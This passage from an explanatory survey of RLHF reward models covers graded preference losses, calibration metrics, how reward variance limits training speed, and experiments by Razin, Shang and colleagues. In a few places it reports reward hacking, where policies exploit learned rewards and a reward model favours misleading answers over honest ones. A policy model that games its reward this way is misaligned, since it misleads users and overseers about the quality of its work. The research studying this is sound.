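Some datasets ask annotators to grade how strongly they prefer one response to another. Afsharrad and colleagues used such grades to test three reward models whose training losses already made some use of them. They froze each model and searched for the thresholds that best converted its score gaps into seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". On 448 held-out pairs, the three models predicted the exact grade 11% to 16% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. A model that learned the thresholds together with the scores reached 30%. The first three models' gaps evidently carried little information about how strongly annotators preferred a response.

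Developers have tried to build strength into the gaps by changing the loss. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used a margin $m$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues give the margins as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a score gap of 4 produces the same loss as a gap of 1 without a margin, so training pushes strongly preferred responses toward wider score gaps. Other developers multiply the loss by the grade, or replace the label with a probability such as 0.95. The next table compares these losses for a pair with the highest grade.

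| Loss | Value at a gap of 1 | Value at a gap of 3 | Gap that minimizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.05 | None |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.69 | None |
| Plain loss times 3 | 0.94 | 0.15 | None |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

Only the soft label sets a finite target for the gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which introduced the multiplied loss, argues that the margin loss is high even when the model ranks the responses correctly, for example with a gap of 1, and may push the model away from correct predictions. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the multiplied loss gave higher average accuracy than the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench, so neither is clearly better. With a margin, $\sigma(g-m)$ and $\sigma(-g-m)$ no longer add up to 1, so the loss doesn't correspond to a probability of choosing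 either response, and applying the plain logistic function to a gap no longer gives a reliable preference probability.

### Comparing one preference with another

Numerical grades are unreliable, since annotators who agree on which response is better often disagree on the number. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) rely on an easier judgment, whether the preference for A over B is stronger or weaker than the preference for C over D. If it is stronger, the score gap between A and B should exceed the gap between C and D, so they use the second gap as the margin for the first. They hold that margin fixed during each update, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

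They tested the idea in DPO, where the score of a response is $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so each trained model both ranks and writes responses. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and compared preferences using AI ratings from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. "Iterative" sampling matched every preference with two weaker ones, which gave all preferences equal weight. "Random" sampling paired preferences at random, which gave strong preferences more weight. A larger reward model judged the responses.

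| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Correlation between gaps and rating differences | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Margin equal to the rating difference | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Loss times the rating difference | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

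Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over plain DPO but produced worse responses than random sampling, which left accuracy unchanged. Choosing the most accurate of the five models would therefore not have given the best responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that the extra accuracy came from pairs with weak preferences, at the expense of accuracy on strong ones. They suggest that the iterative model overfitted to noisy, nearly tied pairs.

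The third row is evidence against the idea that well-proportioned gaps explain the better writing. Multiplying the loss by the rating difference gave the same accuracy and correlation as using that difference as a margin, but a win rate almost 8 points lower. In a smaller experiment with labels from GPT-4.1-mini, the multiplied loss had the highest accuracy and correlation of all the methods, but its win rate against plain DPO was 50.7%, compared with 62.2% for random sampling. The margin may produce better writing because it forces DPO to open wider gaps, which takes the policy further from its starting point, much as a lower $\beta$ would. The experiments also involve no separate reward model, so they don't show what reinforcement learning would do with the scores of a reward model trained on margins.

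### Calibration and how to measure it

A reward model is calibrated if its gaps imply the right percentages. In the definition that *RewardUQ* (2026) uses, let $\hat p = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ be the implied probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Then for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(y \succ y' \mid \hat p = p\big) = p$$

If a reward model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of pairs with a score gap of 1. Tripling all the scores raises the gap in those pairs to 3, which implies a probability of 95%. People still choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, so the model is no longer calibrated, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

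A reliability curve makes such errors visible. The evaluator groups pairs by implied probability and plots, for each group, the share of pairs in which people actually preferred the response. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve is flatter, because its extreme probabilities are more extreme than people's choices. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

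$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share in } B_m - \text{average implied probability in } B_m\,\big|$$

Here $B_1, \dots, B_M$ are the groups, often ten of equal width, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose half of a calibrated model's pairs have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 3. Its accuracy is 84% and its ECE is 0. Tripling the gaps makes the implied probabilities too high by 22 points on the first half and by 5 points on the second, which raises the ECE to 0.13.

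Preference datasets typically list the preferred response first, so the observed share of pairs in which the first response is preferred would be 100% in every group. To avoid this, *RewardUQ* counts each pair twice, once in each order, and reverses the label the second time.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score individual reasoning steps, points out a well-known weakness of ECE: a model that always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of zero. Similarly, a reward model that gives every response the same score implies a 50% preference for each response in every pair, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell a good response from a bad one.

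The simplest way to fix a badly scaled model is temperature scaling, which divides every score gap by one number $T$, chosen to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs. For the model with tripled scores, $T = 3$ restores calibration. Scaling doesn't change the ranking, so accuracy stays the same. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine-learning agents, reports an extreme case in which temperature scaling cut one model's ECE from 0.345 to 0.025 while its accuracy stayed at 54.5%, barely better than chance. The paper's own model, which was about 79% accurate, had an ECE of 0.025 before any scaling.

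Temperature scaling can also put several reward models on a common scale, so that one value of $\beta$ means the same thing for all of them.

### How well calibrated are real reward models?

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic plotted the accuracy of their reward models against the score gap and compared it with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, while those also trained on harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. They trained most of their reward models for only one pass over the data, which left little opportunity to memorize labels.

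Bai and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised it. They gave several reasons: very good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Even a perfectly calibrated model should be less accurate when score gaps are small, so the drop alone isn't evidence of miscalibration. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they say that their models become less calibrated at higher scores.

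They concluded that, within the range of scores they had tested, a policy that reliably earns a given reward in reinforcement learning should beat a reference model at a predictable rate. They also expected further training to bring diminishing returns once scores are high. The predicted win rate depends on how the gains are distributed across responses. If every response improves by 1 point, the policy should win 73% of comparisons. If half improve by 2 points and half don't improve, the average gain is the same, but the policy should win only 69%.

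Other reward models are far more overconfident. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry model for eight passes through a dataset, and it made 433 errors on RewardBench. In those errors, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, which implies 98% confidence that the worse response was better, and some gaps were as large as 20. Their own model, with graded labels and regularized thresholds, made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. It ranks responses better, but its smaller gaps may largely reflect a difference in scale, since dividing the plain model's scores by 8 would also bring its average wrong gap below 0.5 without correcting any errors.

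*RewardUQ* found ECE mostly below 0.1 on RewardBench for a range of models trained on other data. That is encouraging, but the researchers had first discarded configurations with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so the result is for models selected for calibration.

The broadest recent measurement is by Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, who evaluated the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. That benchmark asks for the one correct response among four, so they measured calibration for the top choice instead of for pairs. The natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives response $i$ this chance of being best:

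$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in the first two categories, whereas a small mistake in mathematics can make the whole answer wrong.

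There are two reasons to be cautious about this correlation. First, part of it follows from how calibration error is calculated. When gaps are so large that nearly every implied probability is close to 0 or 1, the error depends only on how often the model is wrong, so more accurate models automatically look better calibrated. Second, the formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and divides each raw score by the sum of all four scores. If the calculation followed this formula, the result would depend on each model's arbitrary zero level.

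In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), accuracy and calibration also improved together for models that predict a probability for each quality rating. Across three models of the same size, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70% to 81% to 91%, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 27% to 11% to 5%. Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same, as it does with temperature scaling.

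### The limits of calibration

Calibration determines the scale of a reward model's scores on the data where calibration was measured. If one reward model's scores are three times another's, at most one can be calibrated, unless all the score gaps are zero. Temperature scaling puts both models' scores on the same scale.

Calibration doesn't determine the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose people prefer the better response 60% of the time on half of the pairs and 90% of the time on the other half. One reward model distinguishes the two kinds of pair and gives them gaps of 0.41 and 2.20. Another can't distinguish them and gives every pair a gap of 1.10, which implies that people prefer the better response 75% of the time. Both models favour the same response in every pair, agree with people 75% of the time, and are calibrated. They would still train different policies, because the second gives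 weak and strong preferences the same gap.

Calibration also doesn't show that a response's value to people rises linearly with its score. A policy that improves a response by 3 points wins 95% of comparisons with the old one, and another 3 points raises that to 99.8%. Both steps add the same amount to the training objective, although the second changes far fewer people's choices. Whether the second step should count as much depends on what those choices are about, which we can't tell from the comparisons. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward for simplicity, but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so and that it might be better to penalize bad responses more heavily.

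Calibration on existing data is also weak evidence of calibration on responses that the policy has yet to write. Bai and colleagues tested their largest model on comparisons written by people, although its training data contained only responses from language models. The model was confidently wrong on a few of them, each time preferring a sophisticated but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Reward hacking makes such errors more common as the policy trains.

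In another experiment, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two reward models agreed at first. In their main example, after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used for training began to give the policy higher scores than the other did. To address this, they kept collecting comparisons of the newest policies' responses and retrained both the reward models and the policies about once a week.

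## How do score gaps change the speed and path of training?

Even when two reward models rank every response the same way, the gaps between the scores each model gives affect how fast a policy improves and which responses it favours along the way. If a policy's common responses all have nearly the same score, each update is tiny. If a common response scores fairly well, the policy may settle on it long before it finds a better one. Both effects have been proved mathematically for simplified policies, but the evidence from real language models is weaker.

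### Reward variance and the size of an update

For a given prompt, reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the current policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The last expression is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the variance unchanged, while multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. A response that the policy almost never produces adds little to the variance unless its score is extreme.

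To see why variance limits the size of an update, take a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly makes $y$ more likely and takes the extra probability from the other responses in proportion to how likely they are. The average score then changes at the rate

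$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

The gradient is the list of these rates, and its squared length is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]$$

The gradient can't be longer than the standard deviation of the scores. When all the likely responses score about the same, small changes to the policy barely affect the average score, so the gradient is small. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that this happens whether the average score is high or low, so a small gradient doesn't mean that the policy has finished learning.

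The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the starting policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All four sets of scores rank C first and A last.

| Scores for A, B, C | Reward variance | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.61 | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.94 | −0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
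| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.00006 | −0.0035 | 0.0009 | 0.0026 |

The first two rows have almost the same variance, yet training raises B's logit in one and lowers it in the other. Variance limits how fast the policy can move but is of little use for predicting the direction.

A real language model builds a response token by token, and all its responses share the same parameters. For this case, Razin and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which is that the gradient's length is at most proportional to the cube root of the variance. Their proof splits the responses into two groups. Responses that score within a distance $c$ of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. The others can score far from the average, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, which limits their contribution too. Setting $c$ proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$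 makes both limits proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$. The KL penalty doesn't affect the bound at the start of training, because the policy still equals the reference and the penalty's gradient is zero.

### A minimum training time

A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when variance is low, the rate at which the gradient can grow is low as well. They study gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, in which time is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Let $V_0$ be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. For rewards between −1 and 1, the time $t_\gamma$ that the policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$ satisfies

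$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\big\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\beta)}\big\}}{8\,L^2\,G^2} \cdot \frac{1}{V_0^{1/3}}$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens and $G$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the reward used in training and to the ground-truth reward alike. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

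This is only a lower bound, so although low variance guarantees slow progress, training can still be slow when variance is high. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, which would require averaging over every possible response, but real training estimates them from a few samples. $G$ can also change during training, and a large increase could offset low variance, although Razin and colleagues see no sign of that in their experiments.

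Changing the algorithm doesn't necessarily help. Most developers use the optimizer Adam, which rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, but *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* reports that a prompt with low variance still contributes very little compared with the others. The paper proves that the gradient also vanishes under PPO.

### Perfect accuracy with arbitrarily slow training

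However accurate a reward model is, the variance of its scores can be arbitrarily low. Razin and colleagues use this to construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains a policy more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. The proof covers tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every response to every prompt.

Pick any large number $T$. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but squeezes all its scores between 0 and $1/T$. The time to gain $\gamma$ in ground-truth reward is then at least

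$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; 2\,|S|\,\big(1 - e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\,T$$

where $|S|$ is the number of training prompts. Since $T$ can be as large as we like, so can the time. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to a single good response and puts all the others in the wrong order with scores near 0. If the KL penalty is small enough, the time it needs is at most proportional to one over the good response's starting probability, regardless of $T$.

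The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, including 100% for both. If the good response is the best one, two reward models can both rank every response correctly and still train policies at very different speeds. The result therefore applies to reward models with the same ranking, not only when one is accurate and the other isn't.

In this construction, though, the slow reward model differs from a fast one largely in scale, so a developer could fix it by multiplying its scores by $T$. Razin and colleagues mention a case that is harder to fix, in which the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses and a high score to an unlikely one. Its scores already span a wide range, but the policy rarely produces the high-scoring response.

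### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they had first fine-tuned on example answers. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the ground truth and relabelled the UltraFeedback preference data with it. They then used 80% of the data to train reward models and kept about 8,300 prompts for reinforcement learning with RLOO.

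The researchers trained five reward models that differed only in their training pairs. The pairs were on-policy (the starting policy wrote both responses) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and the remaining prompts kept their original UltraFeedback responses. A sixth reward model was a copy of the ground-truth reward that ranked the responses to each prompt the same way but scored them closer together. The researchers also trained a policy on the ground-truth reward itself. They did three policy training runs with each reward, each lasting six epochs.

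| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
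| Low-variance copy of the ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate copy raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the ground-truth reward raised it less than training on one of the learned reward models. After one epoch, the correlation between a model's variance and the gain in ground-truth reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was negative, at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, as one would expect if variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in a good direction.

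These correlations come from only six reward models, and the copy strongly affects them because it has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. On the policy's own responses, variance and accuracy rank the five trained models in the same order, so either could explain why the models with more on-policy data did better.

The correlation with ground-truth gains was also much weaker when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B.

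| Set-up | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in ground-truth reward | Variance plus accuracy, and gain in ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

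The last row complicates the explanation. In the other set-ups, Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, to put the models on a common scale. That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, which have no effect on training. A variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance in scores is between responses to the same prompt. In the last set-up, they instead divided by the square root of the average variance within prompts, which gives every reward model the same average variance at the start. The models that had ranked higher on the original measure still tended to produce larger gains. Unequal average variance can't have caused that, so the original measure must partly reflect something else, such as how well a model distinguishes between the policy's own responses.

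More accurate rewards worked better in longer training. When policies were trained on the learned reward models, their ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the ground truth itself, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given ground-truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. These results use a reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's judgements, so a policy that scores well on it may not please people as much.

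### What the low-variance copy tests

The ground-truth reward and its copy are the experiment's cleanest comparison because they rank the responses to every prompt identically. Razin and colleagues made the copy by multiplying the ground-truth reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They report that changing the factor or the share of prompts it applied to didn't significantly alter the trends.

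The variance averages 0.111 overall, but about 0.22 on the prompts that were not rescaled. On the rescaled prompts, it is about a million times smaller than before. The copy is close to a ground-truth reward that covers only half of the prompts. The relative gaps between responses to each prompt are unchanged, so the experiment tests the effect of varying the reward scale between prompts, not of spacing responses differently.

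Average variance falls by a factor of 2.3, which raises the minimum time by only 32%, so the time bound doesn't predict a large slowdown. A simpler explanation for a slowdown is that half of the prompts contribute almost nothing to the updates.

The copy also changes the optimal policy that training moves toward. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, if one response outscores another by 1 point, the optimal policy multiplies their probability ratio by $e^{1/0.05} = e^{20}$ relative to the starting policy. On a rescaled prompt, the same score gap is 0.001 and the factor is $e^{0.02}$, or about 1.02, so the optimal policy for those prompts is almost identical to the starting policy. More training wouldn't make the results match, except to the extent that learning from the other prompts carries over. The experiment shows that two rewards with the same ranking can produce different results, but it doesn't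 show how much of the difference comes from slower training and how much from a different optimal policy.

### Would a higher learning rate or group normalization help?

If one reward model's scores are half of another's on every prompt, doubling the learning rate and halving $\beta$ compensates, at least with exact gradients. This doesn't work for the copy, because the learning rate affects updates on all prompts. A rate 1,000 times higher would restore the size of the updates on the rescaled prompts but wreck training on the rest. Razin and colleagues found that changing the learning rate didn't noticeably change the trends they observed, except that very high rates made training unstable. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends either. They suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise may dominate the estimates, and larger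 rewards amplify that noise too.

Group normalization should largely fix the copy. With $\bar r$ as the group's mean score and $s$ as its standard deviation, the factor of 0.001 cancels:

$$\frac{0.001\,r_i - 0.001\,\bar r}{0.001\,s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The copy and the original then give every response the same advantage. In practice the match isn't exact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the copy's rescaled rewards had a standard deviation of 0.0005 and the constant were 0.0001, its advantages would shrink by a sixth. This remains a prediction, since Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with publicly available reward models, not the copy.

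*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a reason normalization can speed up training in general. It proves that, for policies whose logits are linear in their parameters, reward variance limits both the slope and the curvature of the objective on each prompt. When a prompt's reward variance is low, the objective curves little, so the policy can take longer steps without overshooting, and normalization lengthens the steps on those prompts.

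*MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images and text, seems to disagree, arguing that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO. The two claims are compatible once we specify which reward measures the improvement. On one of the rescaled prompts, the same update raises the copy's scores by only a thousandth as much as it raises the ground-truth reward. A developer who watched only the copy's scores would see slow progress on a prompt where the policy was improving normally.

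*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to raise their variance under the starting policy before GRPO computes advantages. Raising the variance lowers the minimum possible training time but doesn't guarantee that the actual time falls, so the time bound doesn't prove that training will be faster, although the paper cites it as proof. GRPO also removes any increase in variance that comes only from scaling up the rewards, and extra variance among equally good responses can do harm.

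### The best reward model depends on the starting policy

Variance depends on which responses a policy writes, so one reward model can separate a weak policy's responses well and a strong policy's badly. Suppose two reward models rank four responses in the same order, A lowest and D highest. The first scores them 0, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the second scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2. For a weak policy that writes A half the time and B half the time, the variance is 0.25 under the first model and 0.0025 under the second. For a strong policy that writes C and D equally often, the figures are reversed.

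Razin and colleagues prove for tabular policies that the better reward model to train with can depend on the initial policy. In their proof, one reward model gives 1 to one good response and −1 to everything else, and a second reward model does the same for a different good response. A policy that sometimes writes the first good response but hardly ever writes the second improves quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second. For a policy with these probabilities reversed, the second reward model is better. All these policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so a difference in initial quality can't explain the result.

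They also trained several language models with RLOO for two epochs, using four public reward models. The table shows the average gain in ground-truth reward for the three smaller policies.

| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
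| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it never produced the largest gain in ground-truth reward.

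One comparison in these results is evidence against using variance to predict how much a policy will improve. The two GRM models were equally accurate on Pythia-1B's own responses, at 70.0%. GRM-Llama had the higher variance, 0.528 against 0.405, and was more accurate on UltraFeedback responses. Yet it produced smaller gains in both ground-truth reward and its own score. The difference in ground-truth gain was larger with GRPO, at 0.067 for GRM-Llama against 0.131 for the other model. The two models may rank responses differently, so their rankings, their score gaps or both could explain the result.

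### How a fairly good response can trap a policy

High variance at the start doesn't ensure fast training, because the variance can collapse later. Shang and colleagues show how this happens when a policy often writes a response of middling quality and seldom writes the best one. Their basic case has one prompt, exact gradients, no KL penalty and an independent direction in the parameters for each response. Each response's logit then changes at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$, as before. The logit of a likely response with a modest advantage can therefore grow faster than that of an unlikely response with a large advantage.

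In their example there are five responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. The middling response has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%. The other three have rewards of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.45 \times 1 = 0$$

The best response's logit grows at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and the middling response's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, eight times as fast. A response becomes more likely only if its logit grows faster than the average over the policy's responses, which is 0.135 here. The best response's logit grows more slowly than that, so the response loses probability even though it has the highest reward.

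As the policy concentrates on the middling response, most of the variance disappears. If it writes that response 99% of the time and splits the rest equally between the best response and the bad ones, the variance has fallen from 0.82 to 0.016, and the best response's logit grows about 50 times more slowly than at the start. In simulations, Shang and colleagues found that the delay grew as they lowered the best response's starting probability from 15% to 10% and then 5%. Training with sampled gradients showed the same pattern.

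If the middling response is given a reward of −1 instead of 0.8, the policy moves straight towards the best response. The altered reward matches the ground truth less closely and has a lower initial variance (0.19 instead of 0.82), but it trains the policy faster.

Their theorem bounds the time needed to approach the maximum reward when the best response's starting probability, $p$, is small enough. This time is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ under the original reward and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ under the altered one. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but the ratio of the bounds grows slowly, doubling only when $p$ becomes about 8,000 times smaller. The theorem also requires the bad responses to start with a total probability of at most 8% when the middling reward is 0.8. In the simulated example they start at 45%, which is outside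 the range the theorem covers, so the example suggests that the effect is more general.

### Avoiding the trap without changing the ranking

Giving the middling response a reward of −1 ties it with the bad responses, which changes the ranking. A smaller change would keep the order. The next table uses the same starting probabilities, and its last column shows how fast the best response's probability initially rises or falls, as a proportion of its current value per unit of time.

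| Rewards of the best, middling and bad responses | Original ranking kept? | Starting variance | Initial growth of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, −1 | Yes | 0.82 | −0.085 |
| 1, 0, −1 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| 1, −0.9, −1 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.111 |
| 3, 0.8, −1 | Yes | 1.21 | 0.037 |
| 1, −1, −1 | No | 0.19 | 0.122 |

Giving the middling response any reward between −1 and −0.8 keeps the ranking and puts that response below the starting policy's average. The policy's average reward never falls under gradient flow, so the middling response has a negative advantage throughout training and can't become a trap of this kind. Widening the gap at the top, as in the fourth row, also helps the best response at first. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number would only make the policy follow its original path faster, including the detour.

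These examples isolate the effect of score gaps better than the Pythia experiment does. They use only one prompt, the ranking is the same, and without a KL penalty the best policy is the same too. The relative gaps alone determine whether the policy initially moves towards the best response or away from it.

### When does a wrong score do harm?

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on training. They define an error as any score that differs from the ground-truth reward.

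| Error | Usual effect on ground-truth reward |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the starting average | Benign, unless it is the best response: it doesn't attract probability |
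| A response that the starting policy hardly ever writes gets the wrong score | Benign over a limited time |
| A middling but likely response gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The error in the first row requires a ranking mistake, but score gaps alone can cause all the others, even in a reward model with perfect accuracy. In a comparison of 13 reward models, versions of accuracy that account for the categories only weakly predicted results.

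The categories depend on how similarly the network represents the responses. In the basic case, raising one response's logit doesn't change the others, but responses in a real network share parameters. Shang and colleagues represent each response as a list of features and take the inner product of the best response's features and the middling one's. If it is negative, pushing the middling response up pushes the best one down, which makes the trap worse. They prove that, for some starting policies, the average reward never rises above the middling response's reward, even though some parameters would make the best response almost certain. So even when two reward models share a best policy, training is not guaranteed to reach it.

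If the inner product is positive, learning to write the middling response can also make the best one more likely. When the two are similar enough, giving the middling response a low reward is harmful and can prevent the policy from ever favouring the best one. For example, a good but incomplete proof might be a useful step towards a complete one, while a polished refusal to answer probably wouldn't be. It is impossible to tell which case applies from the ranking or the gaps.

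Shang and colleagues also looked for the trap in real language models. They added two formatting constraints to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that a response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. The second reward gives partly correct responses the same score as wrong ones, so it doesn't keep the full ranking. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy than the other, the policy could learn only the easier one under partial credit, despite group normalization. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both constraints in about half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, probably because it wrote too few fully correct responses to learn from. With other pairs of constraints, the policy learned both quickly under partial credit, even though one was much harder at the start.

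## What happens when the same scores are rescaled, squashed or rounded before training?

Transforming the scores of a single reward model is the most direct way to test whether the scale and spacing of scores matter, because every version comes from the same network and ranks the responses identically unless the transformation creates ties. In one set of PPO runs, the policy trained on raw scores won almost none of its comparisons with a baseline, while a policy trained on a squashed version of the same scores won about 70%. However, much of that difference may come from a stronger effective KL penalty and more stable training rather than from the new spacing of the scores.

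### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Any increasing function keeps the order of the scores, so a developer needs a reason to pick one. Wang and colleagues start from a goal: the trained policy should write what the starting policy would write if it wrote only good responses. Let $G = 1$ mean that a response is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given that it is good is proportional to

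$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(G=1 \mid x,y)$$

Raising the last factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets the developer control how strongly training favours good responses:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log P(G=1 \mid x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with $\log P(G=1 \mid x,y)$ in place of the score, so using that logarithm as the reward makes the target policy optimal.

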